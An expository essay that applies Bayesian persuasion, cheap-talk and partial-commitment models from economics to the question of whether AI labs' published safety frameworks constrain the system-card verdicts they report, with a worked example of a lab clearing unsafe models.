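# Does a published safety framework bind an AI lab? Commitment power in persuasion models and in practice

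## The problem: a published rule for reporting, and reports that may not follow it

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which set out in advance how they will test their models for severe risks, which safeguards they will add at each level of risk, and what they will report. When a company releases a new model, it also publishes a system card (some companies call it a model card) that reports what the tests found. Readers usually assume that the company followed its own framework in producing the card, but they can seldom check.

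In May 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is meant to satisfy new laws in California and the European Union. The framework sorts models into three tiers of risk for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of human control over a model. OpenAI promises to test each covered model before deployment, to hold back a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and to publish details of its assessments at launch, in a system card or another report. On September 3 it released GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra has reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) better than its predecessor, and drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding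 tasks.

Readers cannot infer from these results which rules produced them. OpenAI writes in the framework that it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold partly by "holistic judgment", which nobody outside the company can rerun. It is also unclear which rules the card should be checked against. Astra's "Critical" rating belongs to the Preparedness Framework, an older document that OpenAI (2026) called the foundation of its approach when it announced the new one, and the two may define catastrophic risk differently. On September 22, OpenAI corrected some of the card's health scores after finding that it had misconfigured a test, and readers learned of the error from OpenAI. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that a watchdog group accused OpenAI that month of leaving out risk assessments. Such omissions are easier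 to spot than a complete-looking card produced by a procedure other than the published one.

OpenAI is one of many companies that publish a safety framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the research nonprofit METR, covers the frameworks of twelve companies. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment, some form of oversight and a way of updating the framework. Nine set thresholds of dangerous capability, eight give conditions under which the company would stop developing a model, and seven say the company intends to draw out a model's full capabilities when testing it. System cards vary more than frameworks do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates three models "High" for cyber and for biological and chemical risk, and below "High" for the ability to improve AI itself. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview reports tests under two of Anthropic's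 own frameworks, and also covers cybersecurity skills, alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and the model's welfare.

### Messages and beliefs

Economists have studied the underlying problem since the early 1980s, mostly with prosecutors, sellers and lobbyists in mind. They call the party that reports the sender, here a lab, and the party that acts on the report the receiver, which may be a regulator, a customer or the public. The state is the fact the receiver cares about but cannot see, here whether a new model is adequately safe. The message is what the sender reports. A disclosure policy is a rule that gives the probability of each message in each state, such as "Clear every safe model, and one unsafe model in ten." Economists also call this rule a signaling scheme, an experiment or an information structure.

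Suppose that 30% of new models are adequately safe and that everyone knows this rate. The lab reports either "cleared" or "not cleared". The receiver then accepts the model if it is at least 50% likely to be safe, and otherwise rejects it. This cutoff makes sense if the receiver considers accepting an unsafe model exactly as bad as rejecting a safe one. The lab wants the model accepted whether or not it is safe. Its payoff is 1 if the receiver accepts and 0 if not, which economists call a state-independent payoff.

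The 30% is the receiver's prior belief. With nothing else to go on, the receiver rejects every model. A message moves the receiver to a posterior belief, and Bayes' rule fixes how far:

P(safe, given "cleared") = P("cleared", given safe) × P(safe) ÷ P("cleared")

Under the one-in-ten policy, a lab with 1,000 models clears all 300 safe ones and 70 of the 700 unsafe ones. A cleared model is then safe with probability 300/370, or about 81%, and the receiver accepts it. The receiver cannot calculate this probability without knowing how often the lab clears unsafe models.

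### A lab that always follows its rule

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked which policy a sender should choose if it can pick any policy but must announce it and then follow it. The numbers above come from their example, in which a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as often as possible, 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

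A lab that reported truthfully would get 300 of its 1,000 models accepted. It can get more accepted by also clearing some unsafe models. If it clears a share q of the unsafe models, a cleared model is safe with probability 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7q), which is at least one half as long as q is no more than 3/7. So the lab clears all 300 safe models and 3/7 of the 700 unsafe ones, which is another 300. A cleared model is then exactly 50% likely to be safe, and the receiver accepts all 600, even though it knows that only 300 of the 1,000 are safe and that the lab designed the policy to get as many acceptances as it could.

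At exactly 50% the receiver is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume it then does what the sender prefers. This assumption matters little, because a lab that cleared 42% of its unsafe models would make the receiver strictly prefer to accept and would still get 594 models accepted. Any model the lab does not clear is certainly unsafe, because the lab never gains by refusing to clear a safe one. Each safe model it clears lets it clear one unsafe model too.

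No lab would toss a weighted coin for each unsafe model, but the theory does not require that. Kamenica and Gentzkow treat the policy as the choice of an investigation: whom the prosecutor subpoenas, which forensic tests he orders, and what he asks an expert witness. For a lab, the equivalent is a set of tests that every safe model passes and that 3/7 of the unsafe ones also pass. The lab need not know beforehand which unsafe models will pass.

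Under the lab's best policy, the receiver makes the right call on 700 models, accepting 300 safe ones and rejecting 400 unsafe ones. The receiver would also have been right 700 times by rejecting everything, so all of the benefit goes to the lab. A rule can be credible and still be lax. If the lab bound itself just as firmly to telling the truth, the receiver would be right every time, and the lab would have half as many acceptances.

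### A lab that can report anything

Now suppose the lab learns the state first and then sends whichever message it likes. No one can check the message, and sending it does not directly affect the lab's payoff. Economists call this cheap talk, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the original analysis.

If the receiver kept accepting every cleared model, the lab would clear all 1,000. The receiver would accept 700 unsafe models and be right 300 times, much worse than if it had never read a report. A receiver who expects this gives a cleared model the same 30% chance of being safe as any other, and rejects it. Letting the lab choose from more messages does not help. If one message won acceptance more often than another, the lab would send it for every model, so all the messages in use must have the same chance of acceptance. But the beliefs they lead to average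 30%, so at least one message leaves the receiver at 30% or below and is rejected, which means they all are. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (Kamenica and Lin, 2024) gives the same result as the only equilibrium outcome in the prosecutor's case: the judge ignores him and always acquits.

The result depends on how far the two parties' interests conflict. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender privately observes a number and, in equilibrium, reports only which of several ranges it falls in. Under their assumptions, the reports are more informative when the two parties' preferences are closer. A lab that wanted to avoid releasing an unsafe model would have some reason to report truthfully even without commitment. The lab in the example has no such reason, so its reports convey no information.

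The lab thus wins acceptance 60% of the time if its rule binds and never if it does not, and that difference is the value of commitment to the lab. Kamenica and Lin call commitment valuable when the sender's best payoff with it strictly exceeds its best payoff from cheap talk. They show that, except in knife-edge cases, this happens exactly when a committed sender would want to randomize, meaning send different messages in the same state. Suppose the best policy involves no randomizing. The receiver's preference after each message is then strong enough that it would act the same way even if the sender occasionally sent that message in another state. If the sender were ever tempted to swap one message for another, it could therefore gain by building a little swapping into the policy. But the policy is already the best, so the sender has no such temptation and would follow it without commitment.

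In the running example, if the lab told the plain truth, "cleared" would mean a 100% chance that a model is safe, but the receiver requires only 50%. The lab can therefore clear some unsafe models too. If randomizing were banned, commitment would still be valuable to this lab, because committing to tell the plain truth would give it a 30% acceptance rate, compared with zero under cheap talk. But Kamenica and Lin calculate that when the receiver has two actions and there are many possible states, commitment has no value to the sender for about a quarter of all combinations of preferences.

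### Finding the best policy on a graph

The 3/7 came from a little algebra. Kamenica and Gentzkow also give a geometric method, concavification, that works for any payoffs and makes it easy to see how the answer changes with the numbers.

On a graph of the lab's payoff, the horizontal axis is the receiver's belief that a model is safe, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis is what the lab gets if the receiver acts on that belief. The graph is a step, with a payoff of 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or higher. With no report, the receiver's belief is 0.3, so the lab gets 0.

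Any disclosure policy splits that single belief into several. Bayes' rule requires only that these posterior beliefs, weighted by how often each occurs, average to the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the sender can produce any such split with some policy. The lab's expected payoff is the average of the graph's heights at the posteriors, with the same weights. The lab can therefore choose any two points on the graph, one on each side of 0.3, and its expected payoff is the height at 0.3 of the straight line between them.

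Plain truth-telling uses the points at beliefs 0 and 1. At the prior of 0.3, the line between them has a height of 0.3, so the receiver accepts 30% of the time. A steeper line runs from belief 0, where the payoff is 0, to belief 0.5, where the payoff jumps to 1. Its height at the prior is 0.6, the highest any line reaches there. The policy behind it leaves the receiver at belief 0 with probability 0.4 and at belief 0.5 with probability 0.6, which average to the prior of 0.3. The highest reachable points for every possible prior form a new curve, which rises in a straight line to 1 at a belief of 0.5 and is flat afterward. It is the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the original graph. Mathematicians call it the concave closure, and its height at the prior is the commitment payoff, the most the sender can expect when its announced policy always binds.

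If only 10% of models were safe, the lab's best result on the curve would be 20% acceptance. If half or more were safe, the receiver would accept without any report, so the lab would gain nothing from one. If the receiver accepted only when a model was at least 75% likely to be safe, the step would move to the right and the line would be lower. The lab could then clear 40% of its models, made up of the 300 safe ones and 100 unsafe ones.

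### What the commitment assumption contains

*Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) splits the assumption that the sender commits to a policy into three: the sender chooses a policy before the state is known, tells the receiver honestly what it is, and then draws its messages from that policy.

A lab can fail at any of these. It may have no settled policy and decide what counts as "cleared" for each model after seeing the results. It may have a settled policy that differs from the one in its framework, such as a laxer pass mark that all its staff know and apply consistently. Or it may have intended to follow the framework and then dropped it when a flagship model failed a test a week before launch. A rule that is precise enough and dated early enough deals with the missing policy, while an inaccurate framework calls for someone who can compare it with the lab's internal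 documents. Dropping the rule at the last minute is a problem of incentives, which the running example isolates. Once the receiver believes the announcement, the lab has 400 uncleared models, and the receiver would accept any of them if the lab reported "cleared".

All three failures look alike from outside. The receiver sees the message and the announced policy, which the sender published, but not the actual policy, which produced the message. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, which economists call Bayesian persuasion, the two policies are always the same. In cheap talk, the announced policy does not constrain the message at all. In models between these two, the announced policy binds only some of the time.

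Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, divide the commitment assumption differently, into three parts. The receiver knows which tests the sender ran, the sender discloses all the results, and the sender cannot fabricate any. They drop the first two and keep the ban on fabrication. A sender with a state-independent payoff can then still reach the full commitment payoff in equilibrium, so long as it can always run at least one test. Secret testing and selective reporting hurt the sender less than one would guess, because a wary receiver allows for them, but this finding does not extend to fabricated results.

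### Why assume it at all

Kamenica and Gentzkow concede that their assumption is strong and defend it over several pages, partly by arguing that it is weaker than it looks. Under the best policy, a sender who planned a limited investigation is never tempted to dig further after seeing the first results, because a model that has failed is certainly unsafe and a model that has passed already wins acceptance. The outcomes are also the same if the sender can withhold results, provided that the receiver knows which investigation it chose and can verify any results it does report.

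They also list settings in which they think the assumption roughly holds. In some, the law imposes commitment. Under *Brady v. Maryland*, a US prosecutor violates due process by failing to disclose material evidence that favors the accused. In others, an organization commits itself through contracts or reputation, as when a school adopts a coarse grading scale or a university department follows fixed rules about what it will ask for in a tenure review. Sometimes the receiver observes the whole process, as at a soft-drink company's public taste test. Sometimes the sender registers its test in advance and others can verify the results. Major medical journals will consider a randomized trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling patients, and a departure from the registered design renders the study invalid.

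The medical trial is the closest comparison to what labs do, because a framework, like a trial registration, is published before the results. But registration works because it specifies a particular design and because journals and drug regulators refuse studies that depart from it. A framework that leaves the verdict to holistic judgment specifies much less. The taste test is a worse comparison. Customers can try a released model themselves, but OpenAI ran many of the Astra card's safety tests on the model without its product safeguards, a configuration ordinary users never encounter.

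Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating, including cheap talk, costly lies and selective disclosure, can give the sender more than it gets under full commitment. The 60% in the example is therefore the most the lab can get, however credible its commitment is.

The table sets the parts of the persuasion model beside their counterparts at a lab.

| Persuasion model | At an AI lab | In the running example |
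|---|---|---|
| Sender | The lab | Wants every model accepted |
| Receiver | A regulator, a customer or the public | Accepts at 50% or more |
| State | Whether the model is adequately safe | Safe in 30% of cases |
| Announced policy | The safety framework | Clear all safe models and 3/7 of unsafe ones |
| Actual policy | The procedure that in fact produced the system card | Hidden; possibly "clear everything" |
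| Message | The verdict in the system card | "Cleared" or "not cleared" |
| Posterior belief after "cleared" | How safe a well-informed reader of the card thinks the model is | 50% if the lab follows its announced policy, 30% if it clears everything |

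## Theory: when the announced policy binds only some of the time

A lab may usually, but not always, follow its announced policy, and readers may be unable to tell whether it did so this time. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models this case with one additional number, the commitment power χ (chi), which is the probability that the message comes from the announced policy. At χ = 1 the model is Bayesian persuasion, and at χ = 0 it is cheap talk.

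### The model

The game has four steps.

1. The sender publicly announces a disclosure policy.
2. Chance determines the state.
3. With probability χ, the message comes from the announced policy. Otherwise the sender looks at the state and sends any message it likes.
4. The receiver sees the message, but not which of the two ways it came about, and acts.

In the main example, a head of state commissions a report from the central bank, with published methods, and may then press the bank to change the result. There χ is the probability that the bank resists. At a lab, it might be the probability that the safety team's verdict reaches the system card without interference from people trying to meet a launch date. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) uses a version with two states and two actions, and suggests another reading of χ that leaves the algebra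 unchanged. In that reading, the sender can always revise its message, and χ is the probability that it is not the opportunistic type that would do so.

A lab may lack a settled policy, misdescribe the one it has, or drop it under pressure. The model covers only the last case.

In equilibrium three conditions hold. The first is Bayesian updating: the receiver forms its belief from the mixture of the two sources,

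P(message, given state) = χ × P(message under the announced policy) + (1 − χ) × P(message when the sender is free)

This mixture is the actual policy. The second condition is that the receiver does what is best for itself, given that belief. The third is that the sender, whenever the announced policy does not bind it, sends only messages that get it the highest payoff available. The announced policy doesn't have to meet this condition, and may well require a message that the sender would rather not send when the time comes. Lipnowski and his coauthors let the sender choose its favorite equilibrium and ask how high its payoff can be.

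More commitment power never hurts the sender in this model. A lab with χ = 0.9 can achieve any payoff that a lab with χ = 0.8 can by writing the other lab's extra departures into its own announced policy.

### A lab that keeps its word four times in five

In the running example, 300 of the lab's 1,000 models are safe. Suppose that χ = 0.8 and the lab announces the policy that was best under full commitment, which is to clear every safe model and 3/7 of the unsafe ones. It follows this policy for 800 models, 240 safe and 560 unsafe, clearing 240 safe and 240 unsafe ones. For the other 200, it is free to choose. If the receiver accepts cleared models, the lab clears all 200, including 140 unsafe ones. Of the 680 cleared models, 300 are safe, so a cleared model is only about 44% likely to be safe, and a receiver that requires 50% will not accept it.

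The lab can fix this by announcing a stricter policy. If it promises to clear only 2/7 of the unsafe models, it clears 160 of them when the policy binds and 140 when it doesn't, for the same total of 300 as under full commitment. A cleared model is again 50% likely to be safe, and the lab gets 600 models accepted, as before.

For other values of χ, let q be the share of unsafe models that the announced policy clears. The lab actually clears a share χq + (1 − χ) of them, which must not exceed 3/7, so q can be at most 1 − 4/(7χ). The table gives the results per 1,000 models.

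| χ | Share of unsafe models the lab announces it will clear | Unsafe models it clears under the policy | Unsafe models it clears when free | Models accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 300 | 0 | 600 |
| 0.9 | 37% | 230 | 70 | 600 |
| 0.8 | 29% | 160 | 140 | 600 |
| 0.7 | 18% | 90 | 210 | 600 |
| 4/7 (about 0.571) | 0% | 0 | 300 | 600 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0 | 350, if "cleared" won acceptance | 0 |

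As χ falls from 1 to 4/7, the announced policy becomes stricter, but the reports stay equally informative. At χ = 4/7, the lab promises never to clear an unsafe model, yet half of the models it clears are unsafe. The share is the same at χ = 1, where the lab announces that it will clear 3/7 of its unsafe models and always follows that policy. Someone who read only the two frameworks would think the lab at χ = 4/7 was far more careful. The receiver makes the right call on 700 models in every row, including the last, where it rejects everything.

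For a fully committed lab, it hardly mattered how the receiver broke a tie at 50%. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024) show in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* that this holds whenever every action that can be optimal for the receiver is the only optimal action at some belief. Tie-breaking matters just as little for a lab with χ above 4/7. At exactly 4/7, the lab has no stricter policy left to announce, so its 600 acceptances depend on how the receiver breaks the tie.

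### Where acceptance collapses

Below χ = 4/7, no announcement gets any model accepted. Even a lab that promises perfect truthfulness clears unsafe models whenever the policy does not bind it, and once these outnumber the 300 safe ones, "cleared" no longer persuades the receiver. As in cheap talk, a richer set of messages would not help. The lab's payoff therefore drops abruptly, from 600 accepted models at χ = 0.58 to none at 0.57.

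Fréchette and colleagues give the threshold for any prior and any cutoff:

lowest workable χ = (cutoff − prior) ÷ (cutoff × (1 − prior))

With a prior of 30% and a cutoff of 50%, the lab needs χ of at least 0.2/0.35, or 4/7. If the receiver accepts only models that are at least 75% likely to be safe, the lab needs at least 6/7, and with a cutoff of 95% it needs about 0.98. If only 10% of models are safe and the cutoff is 50%, it needs 8/9. A receiver more worried about accepting an unsafe model sets a higher cutoff, so the lab's commitment has to be closer to perfect. Safety frameworks cover risks for which a regulator would presumably set a high cutoff.

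These figures assume that the lab is equally likely to depart from its policy whether a model is safe or unsafe. Lipnowski and his coauthors point out that this may be unrealistic, since an autocrat may find it easier to influence the media when the economy is rich, and they extend their result to let χ differ between states. In the running example, only χ for unsafe models matters, because a lab that is free to ignore its policy still clears safe models, as the policy would. Suppose that a lab follows its policy for every safe model and for half of the unsafe ones. It follows the policy 65% of the time overall, which is above 4/7, but its χ for unsafe models is only 0.5, so the receiver rejects everything. A lab's good record on models that passed easily is therefore little evidence of how often it would follow its policy for unsafe ones.

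The collapse also depends on the lab's ability to lie. Fréchette and colleagues consider verifiable messages, which let a sender withhold facts but not misstate them. With full commitment, the lab still gets 600 models accepted. It stays silent about all the safe models and 3/7 of the unsafe ones, and the receiver accepts the models on which it is silent. With weaker commitment, silence suggests that a model is unsafe, because a lab that is free to choose proves its safe models safe and says nothing about the rest. If a sender tells the truth when it gains nothing by withholding it, as Fréchette and colleagues assume, their formula gives a threshold of χ = 0.7 for the running example. Below that, the receiver no longer accepts models on which the lab is silent, so the lab has to prove every safe model safe. It then gets 300 models accepted instead of none, and the receiver makes no mistakes.

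### A receiver that gains from doubt

When messages are unverifiable, a less credible sender can still be better for the receiver, but this requires more than two actions. In the central bank example, a country's leader wants a firm to invest as much as possible. The economy is good or bad with equal probability, and the firm chooses a large investment (2), a small one (1) or none (0). In a good economy a large investment earns the firm 1 and a small one 3/4. In a bad economy they lose 1 and 1/4. So the firm invests 2 if it thinks the economy at least 75% likely to be good and nothing if it thinks this at most 25% likely. In between it invests 1. (At the two cutoffs it is indifferent, and the tie goes the leader's way.)

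Suppose that 12 of 24 years are good and 12 are bad. With full commitment, the leader's best policy is to have the bank report "good" in 9 of the good years and 3 of the bad ones, and "bad" in the other 12. After a "good" report, the economy is 75% likely to be good, and the firm invests 2. After a "bad" report, it is still 25% likely to be good, and the firm invests 1. Average investment is 3/2. The firm's average profit is 1/4, the same as if it ignored the reports and made the small investment every year.

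If χ = 2/3, the leader controls the report in 8 of the 24 years. If the firm kept investing 2 after "good", she would have the bank report "good" in all 8. Only 10 of the 16 "good" reports would then come in good years, and with a 62.5% chance of a good year, the firm would invest only 1.

The leader can announce a completely truthful report. The bank then reports "good" in all 12 good years and, because of her interference, in 4 bad ones. A "good" report is therefore correct in 12 out of 16 years, or exactly 75%, so the firm invests 2. In the remaining 8 years the bank reports "bad", the firm knows that this is true, and it invests nothing. Average investment falls to 4/3 and the firm's average profit rises to 1/3. Lipnowski and colleagues call this productive mistrust.

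The firm gains because bad reports become more informative. Under full commitment, "bad" was vague enough to keep the firm making small investments. Once the leader can interfere, she has to make up for the false "good" reports to come by plainly admitting to some bad years that she would otherwise have left vague. The lab in the running example has no vague bad report to clarify, because "not cleared" already means that a model is certainly unsafe. Lipnowski and his coauthors show that productive mistrust cannot occur if, in every such two-state problem, each of a committed sender's best messages either reveals the state or wins the sender its best possible outcome. If this condition fails, then outside knife-edge cases, there is some prior and some pair of χ values at which the receiver does strictly better with the less credible sender.

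That result does not mean that doubt usually helps. In the central bank example the gain exists only within a narrow range:

| χ | Average investment | Firm's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 or more | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 1.40 | 0.30 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Below 2/3 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The firm's profit is highest when the announced policy binds with probability 2/3, the lowest probability at which the leader can still influence the firm. Below that, even a truthful announcement cannot raise the probability of "good" to 75%, so the leader does best by telling the firm nothing, and the firm invests 1 every year.

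A regulator that can approve a model, approve it with restrictions or refuse it has three options, as the firm does. A fully trusted lab might report vague "concerns" about a dangerous model and so obtain a restricted approval. If the regulator trusted the lab somewhat less, the lab might have to report some of these models as plainly unsafe to protect the value of its good reports. But a regulator that wanted to exploit this would have to keep χ within the useful range, and if χ fell even slightly too low, the regulator would lose the information altogether.

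### Capping the graph

Both examples are small enough to solve by counting. The general solution adapts the graph method from the full-commitment case, where the sender can join any two points with a straight line. In cheap talk, the sender can use only horizontal lines, because all its messages must give it the same payoff.

With partial commitment, Lipnowski and his coauthors sort the messages into two groups. The top messages all give the sender the highest payoff of any message, and the sender uses only these when the announced policy doesn't bind it. The lower messages come only from the announced policy. Their payoffs can differ, but none can exceed the top payoff, or an unbound sender would switch to that message. The authors therefore cap the graph at the top payoff and take the concave closure of the capped graph to find what the lower messages are worth.

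One more constraint depends on χ. The sender is free with probability 1 − χ, and then it sends only top messages. So for each state, the joint probability of that state and a top message must be at least (1 − χ) times the state's prior probability. In the running example, the top message is "cleared", and at the lab's optimum a model is both unsafe and cleared with probability 0.3. This must be at least (1 − χ) × 0.7, which again gives χ ≥ 4/7.

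The cap has no effect in that example because the lab's payoff never exceeds 1. The cap would matter if some receivers offered more than ordinary acceptance, such as an exemption from further review, for models at least 95% likely to be safe. At χ = 0.8, the lab could not get this exemption for any model. Even if a model was certainly safe and the lab was following its policy, no message could communicate this, because a lab free to ignore its policy would send the same message about an unsafe model.

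Lipnowski and his coauthors use this method to show that collapses are common. For some prior and some χ, a small loss of commitment power causes a sudden drop in the sender's payoff, unless the sender would get its best outcome in every state even if the receiver knew the state. That exception doesn't cover a lab that wants unsafe models accepted. Drops at χ = 1 are rare, however, and can occur only if the receiver must rule out some state completely before it will do what the sender most wants. For example, a receiver that demanded certainty would accept 300 models from a fully committed lab and none from a lab that kept its word 99 times in 100. With any lower cutoff, the full-commitment solution survives a sufficiently small chance of interference, which gives some support to the many papers that assume χ = 1.

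### Senders that care about the state

We have assumed so far that the lab wants acceptance whether or not its model is safe. Real labs also stand to lose from releasing a dangerous model, and in that case commitment can benefit both sides.

In Crawford and Sobel's best-known example, adapted here to AI labs, a model's risk lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The regulator wants the level of restriction to match the risk, the lab wants it lower by a fixed amount, and each loses the square of the distance from its preferred level. After reading a report, the regulator sets the restriction at the risk it expects. The lab's average loss is the square of the fixed amount plus the average squared error in the regulator's estimate. Reports can reduce only the error, so before the lab knows the risk, it wants its reports to be as informative as possible, just as the regulator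 does. The lab is tempted to understate the risk only after learning what it is, so both benefit if the lab can commit beforehand to reporting it accurately.

Lipnowski and colleagues report two results for senders whose payoff may depend on the state. A higher probability of commitment never makes such a sender worse off, and in Crawford and Sobel's example, any positive probability can make both parties strictly better off than cheap talk does. In the running example, by contrast, all the benefit of commitment went to the lab. So whether the public gains from binding a lab depends partly on how much the lab itself minds releasing something dangerous.

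χ also makes no difference when commitment is worth nothing to the sender. Kamenica and Lin calculate that this is true of about a quarter of preference combinations when there are two actions and many states. Suppose the lab simply names the action it wants. The receiver goes along if it also prefers that action on average over the states in which the lab wants it. For randomly chosen preferences, this holds with probability 1/2 for each of two actions, and so for both with probability 1/4. With three actions, the share is (1/3)³, or 1/27. If a regulator can approve, restrict or refuse, commitment is therefore worth something to the lab in most combinations, although nobody knows which combinations are common among real labs and regulators.

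The receiver may be badly informed even when the sender gains nothing from commitment. For instance, when most models are safe, the receiver accepts them all and learns nothing.

Kamenica and Lin apply their theorem to schools. A grading scheme is fair, in the sense used here, if students who are alike in everything that matters to employers or to the school get the same grade. Except in knife-edge cases, a school benefits from binding itself to a grading policy only if its ideal scheme is unfair. An observer who sees a school cap average grades can therefore infer that its ideal scheme would grade some equally good students differently. Similarly, if a lab publishes a framework because being bound makes its reports more persuasive, its ideal policy would treat some equally unsafe models differently, as the policy of clearing 3/7 of them does. The inference fails if the lab has another motive.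 Kamenica and Lin note that a school may cap grades to restrain professors who would rather avoid complaints from students, and a lab's management may likewise want a framework to restrain its product teams.

### A fixed χ that everyone knows

All these models take χ as given. Audits, reputation or law might raise it, but the sender cannot do so within the model. In *Adversarial Elicitation* (Iakovlev, 2026), the decision maker that reads the reports, not the sender, chooses χ, deciding how firmly to bind itself to a rule for responding to them.

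The receiver also knows χ exactly, and the lab knows that it does. Without this assumption, a lab in the running example that slightly overestimates the receiver's trust can have all its models rejected. Suppose the lab believes χ is 0.8 and announces that it will clear 2/7 of its unsafe models, but the receiver believes χ is 0.7. The receiver then expects the lab to clear 350 unsafe models along with the 300 safe ones. On those numbers a cleared model is 46% likely to be safe, so the receiver rejects them all.

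The lab could guard against this by promising never to clear an unsafe model, which would work with any receiver that believes χ is at least 4/7. If χ is in fact 0.8, the lab gets 440 models accepted instead of 600, and the receiver decides correctly on 860 models instead of 700. So a lab's uncertainty about how much others trust it can help the receiver even when the receiver has only two actions, provided the lab responds with a stricter policy rather than a gamble.

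In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026), the sender publicly commits to one experiment, then privately runs more and chooses which outcomes to disclose. The receiver does not know how many more the sender can run. If the receiver is uncertain enough about this, and the sender could gain from selective disclosure after running its best experiment, no equilibrium gives the sender its full commitment payoff. Arieli and Stewart's result on secret testing was more favorable to the sender.

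The receiver in these persuasion models judges each message on its own. At χ = 0.8, the lab announces a policy that would clear 500 of its 1,000 AI models but actually clears 600. A receiver that saw all 1,000 verdicts could count them and notice the difference. Kamenica and Lin make the same point about schools. If a single employer saw every student's grade, it would observe the distribution of grades, and that would be enough to give the school some commitment power.

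## Theory: departures from the policy that the audience cannot see

A receiver that counts verdicts can catch a lab that clears too many models, but not one that clears the promised number and picks the wrong ones, or one that repeats a test in private and publishes only the best result. The last two are undetectable deviations, departures from the announced policy that leave everything the receiver can observe unchanged. In the models with commitment power χ, whether the policy bound the lab was random. Here only the risk of discovery restrains the lab, so whether it follows the policy depends on whether it would gain from a departure it could hide.

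### Swapping verdicts

In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) consider a receiver that sees its own message and the overall share of each message, but not how the sender assigned messages to states. For example, people can often look up how many A's a university awards, but not how professors decided who got them. The receiver would notice if the sender changed the shares, and could then treat its messages as worthless. Lin and Liu therefore call a policy credible if the sender, given how the receiver responds to each message, cannot gain by switching to another policy with the same shares.

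Their main example is a used-car seller with the same numbers as the running example. Of 1,000 cars, 300 are good, and a buyer will pay the fixed price for a car that is at least 50% likely to be good. The seller gets 2 from any sale, 1 from keeping a good car and nothing from keeping a bad one. With full commitment, she would pass all 300 good cars and 300 of the 700 bad ones. She would sell 600 cars, for a total payoff of 1,200.

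If buyers believe that she follows this policy, she can fail all 300 good cars and pass 600 bad ones. The pass rate is still 60%, so nobody notices. She sells as many cars as before and also keeps 300 good ones, which raises her payoff to 1,500. Buyers who expect her to do this will not buy.

No other policy would persuade buyers to buy either. If they bought after some message, at least half the cars with that message would have to be good. Only 30% of all cars are good, so fewer than half the cars with some other message would be good, and buyers would not buy those. The seller would then gain by swapping good cars in the group that sells for bad cars in the group that doesn't. Whatever she announces, she sells nothing, and her payoff is the 300 she gets from keeping the good cars.

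In Lin and Liu's other example, a school grades 1,000 students, 300 of them strong, and an employer hires anyone who is at least 50% likely to be strong. The school's payoff is 2 for each strong student hired, 1 for each weak student hired and 0 for each student not hired. Its best policy under full commitment is again to pass every strong student and 3/7 of the weak ones. This time a swap lowers the school's payoff by 1, because a weak student takes a strong one's job. The school therefore has no reason to depart from its policy, and the employer can rely on that policy without seeing how the school grades.

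A policy is credible if no swap would raise the sender's total payoff. The table shows this test for the two examples and for the lab, which receives a payoff of 1 for any accepted model.

| Sender | Payoff if the good one passes and the bad one fails | Payoff after a swap | Most the sender can credibly get accepted, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used-car seller | 2 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0 |
| School | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 600 |
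| Lab in the running example | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 600 |

With more states and messages, a lab may gain by rotating verdicts among several models even when swapping any two would not help. For example, a lab with three models and three verdicts might earn 1 when a model gets its own verdict, 2 when it gets the next model's and 0 when it gets the remaining one. Swapping any two verdicts leaves the total payoff at 3, but moving all three along by one raises it to 6. Lin and Liu prove that a policy is credible exactly when no rotation of any length would benefit the sender, a condition called cyclical monotonicity. Checking rotations is enough because any rearrangement that keeps the number of each verdict the same can be broken down into them.

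A sender with a state-independent payoff cares only how often the receiver takes each action. A swap never changes that, so every policy passes this test and is credible, including the best one under full commitment. Lin and Liu conclude that the usual commitment assumption is unnecessary in these cases, as long as the receiver can observe the distribution of messages.

When the state does matter to the sender, the outcome depends on whether it shifts both parties' incentives in the same direction. A better used car makes the buyer want the sale more and the seller want it less. Lin and Liu show that opposed incentives like these always rule out useful information. If the incentives shift in the same direction and the receiver has only two actions, at least one full-commitment solution is credible.

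Even this can fail when the receiver has more actions to choose from. Lin and Liu construct a case with four actions in which the sender's best policy uses two vague messages, each covering a mix of high and low states. The sender then gains by moving high states to the message that leads to the higher action and low states to the other, which makes its messages more accurate than it announced. A receiver that expected this would respond with actions the sender likes less, and no credible policy does better for the sender than silence.

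Honest labels can fail the test too. In a version of the car market where buyers bid against each other, suppose the seller has one car worth $9,000 to her and $10,000 to buyers, and another worth $5,000 to her and $6,000 to buyers. If she labels both honestly, she sells them for a total of $16,000. If she swaps the labels, she sells the worse car for $10,000 and keeps the better one, which is worth $9,000 to her, for a total of $19,000. Lin and Liu prove that the seller in such a market cannot credibly disclose anything that would raise her profit, although with full commitment she would reveal every car's quality and sell them all.

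### When a lab would swap

Lin and Liu do not write about AI, but their test applies to the running example. If the receiver could see the verdicts on all 1,000 models, the lab could announce that it will clear 60% of them and get 600 accepted, as under full commitment. If the lab were just as free to lie but the totals were not published, it would get no models accepted.

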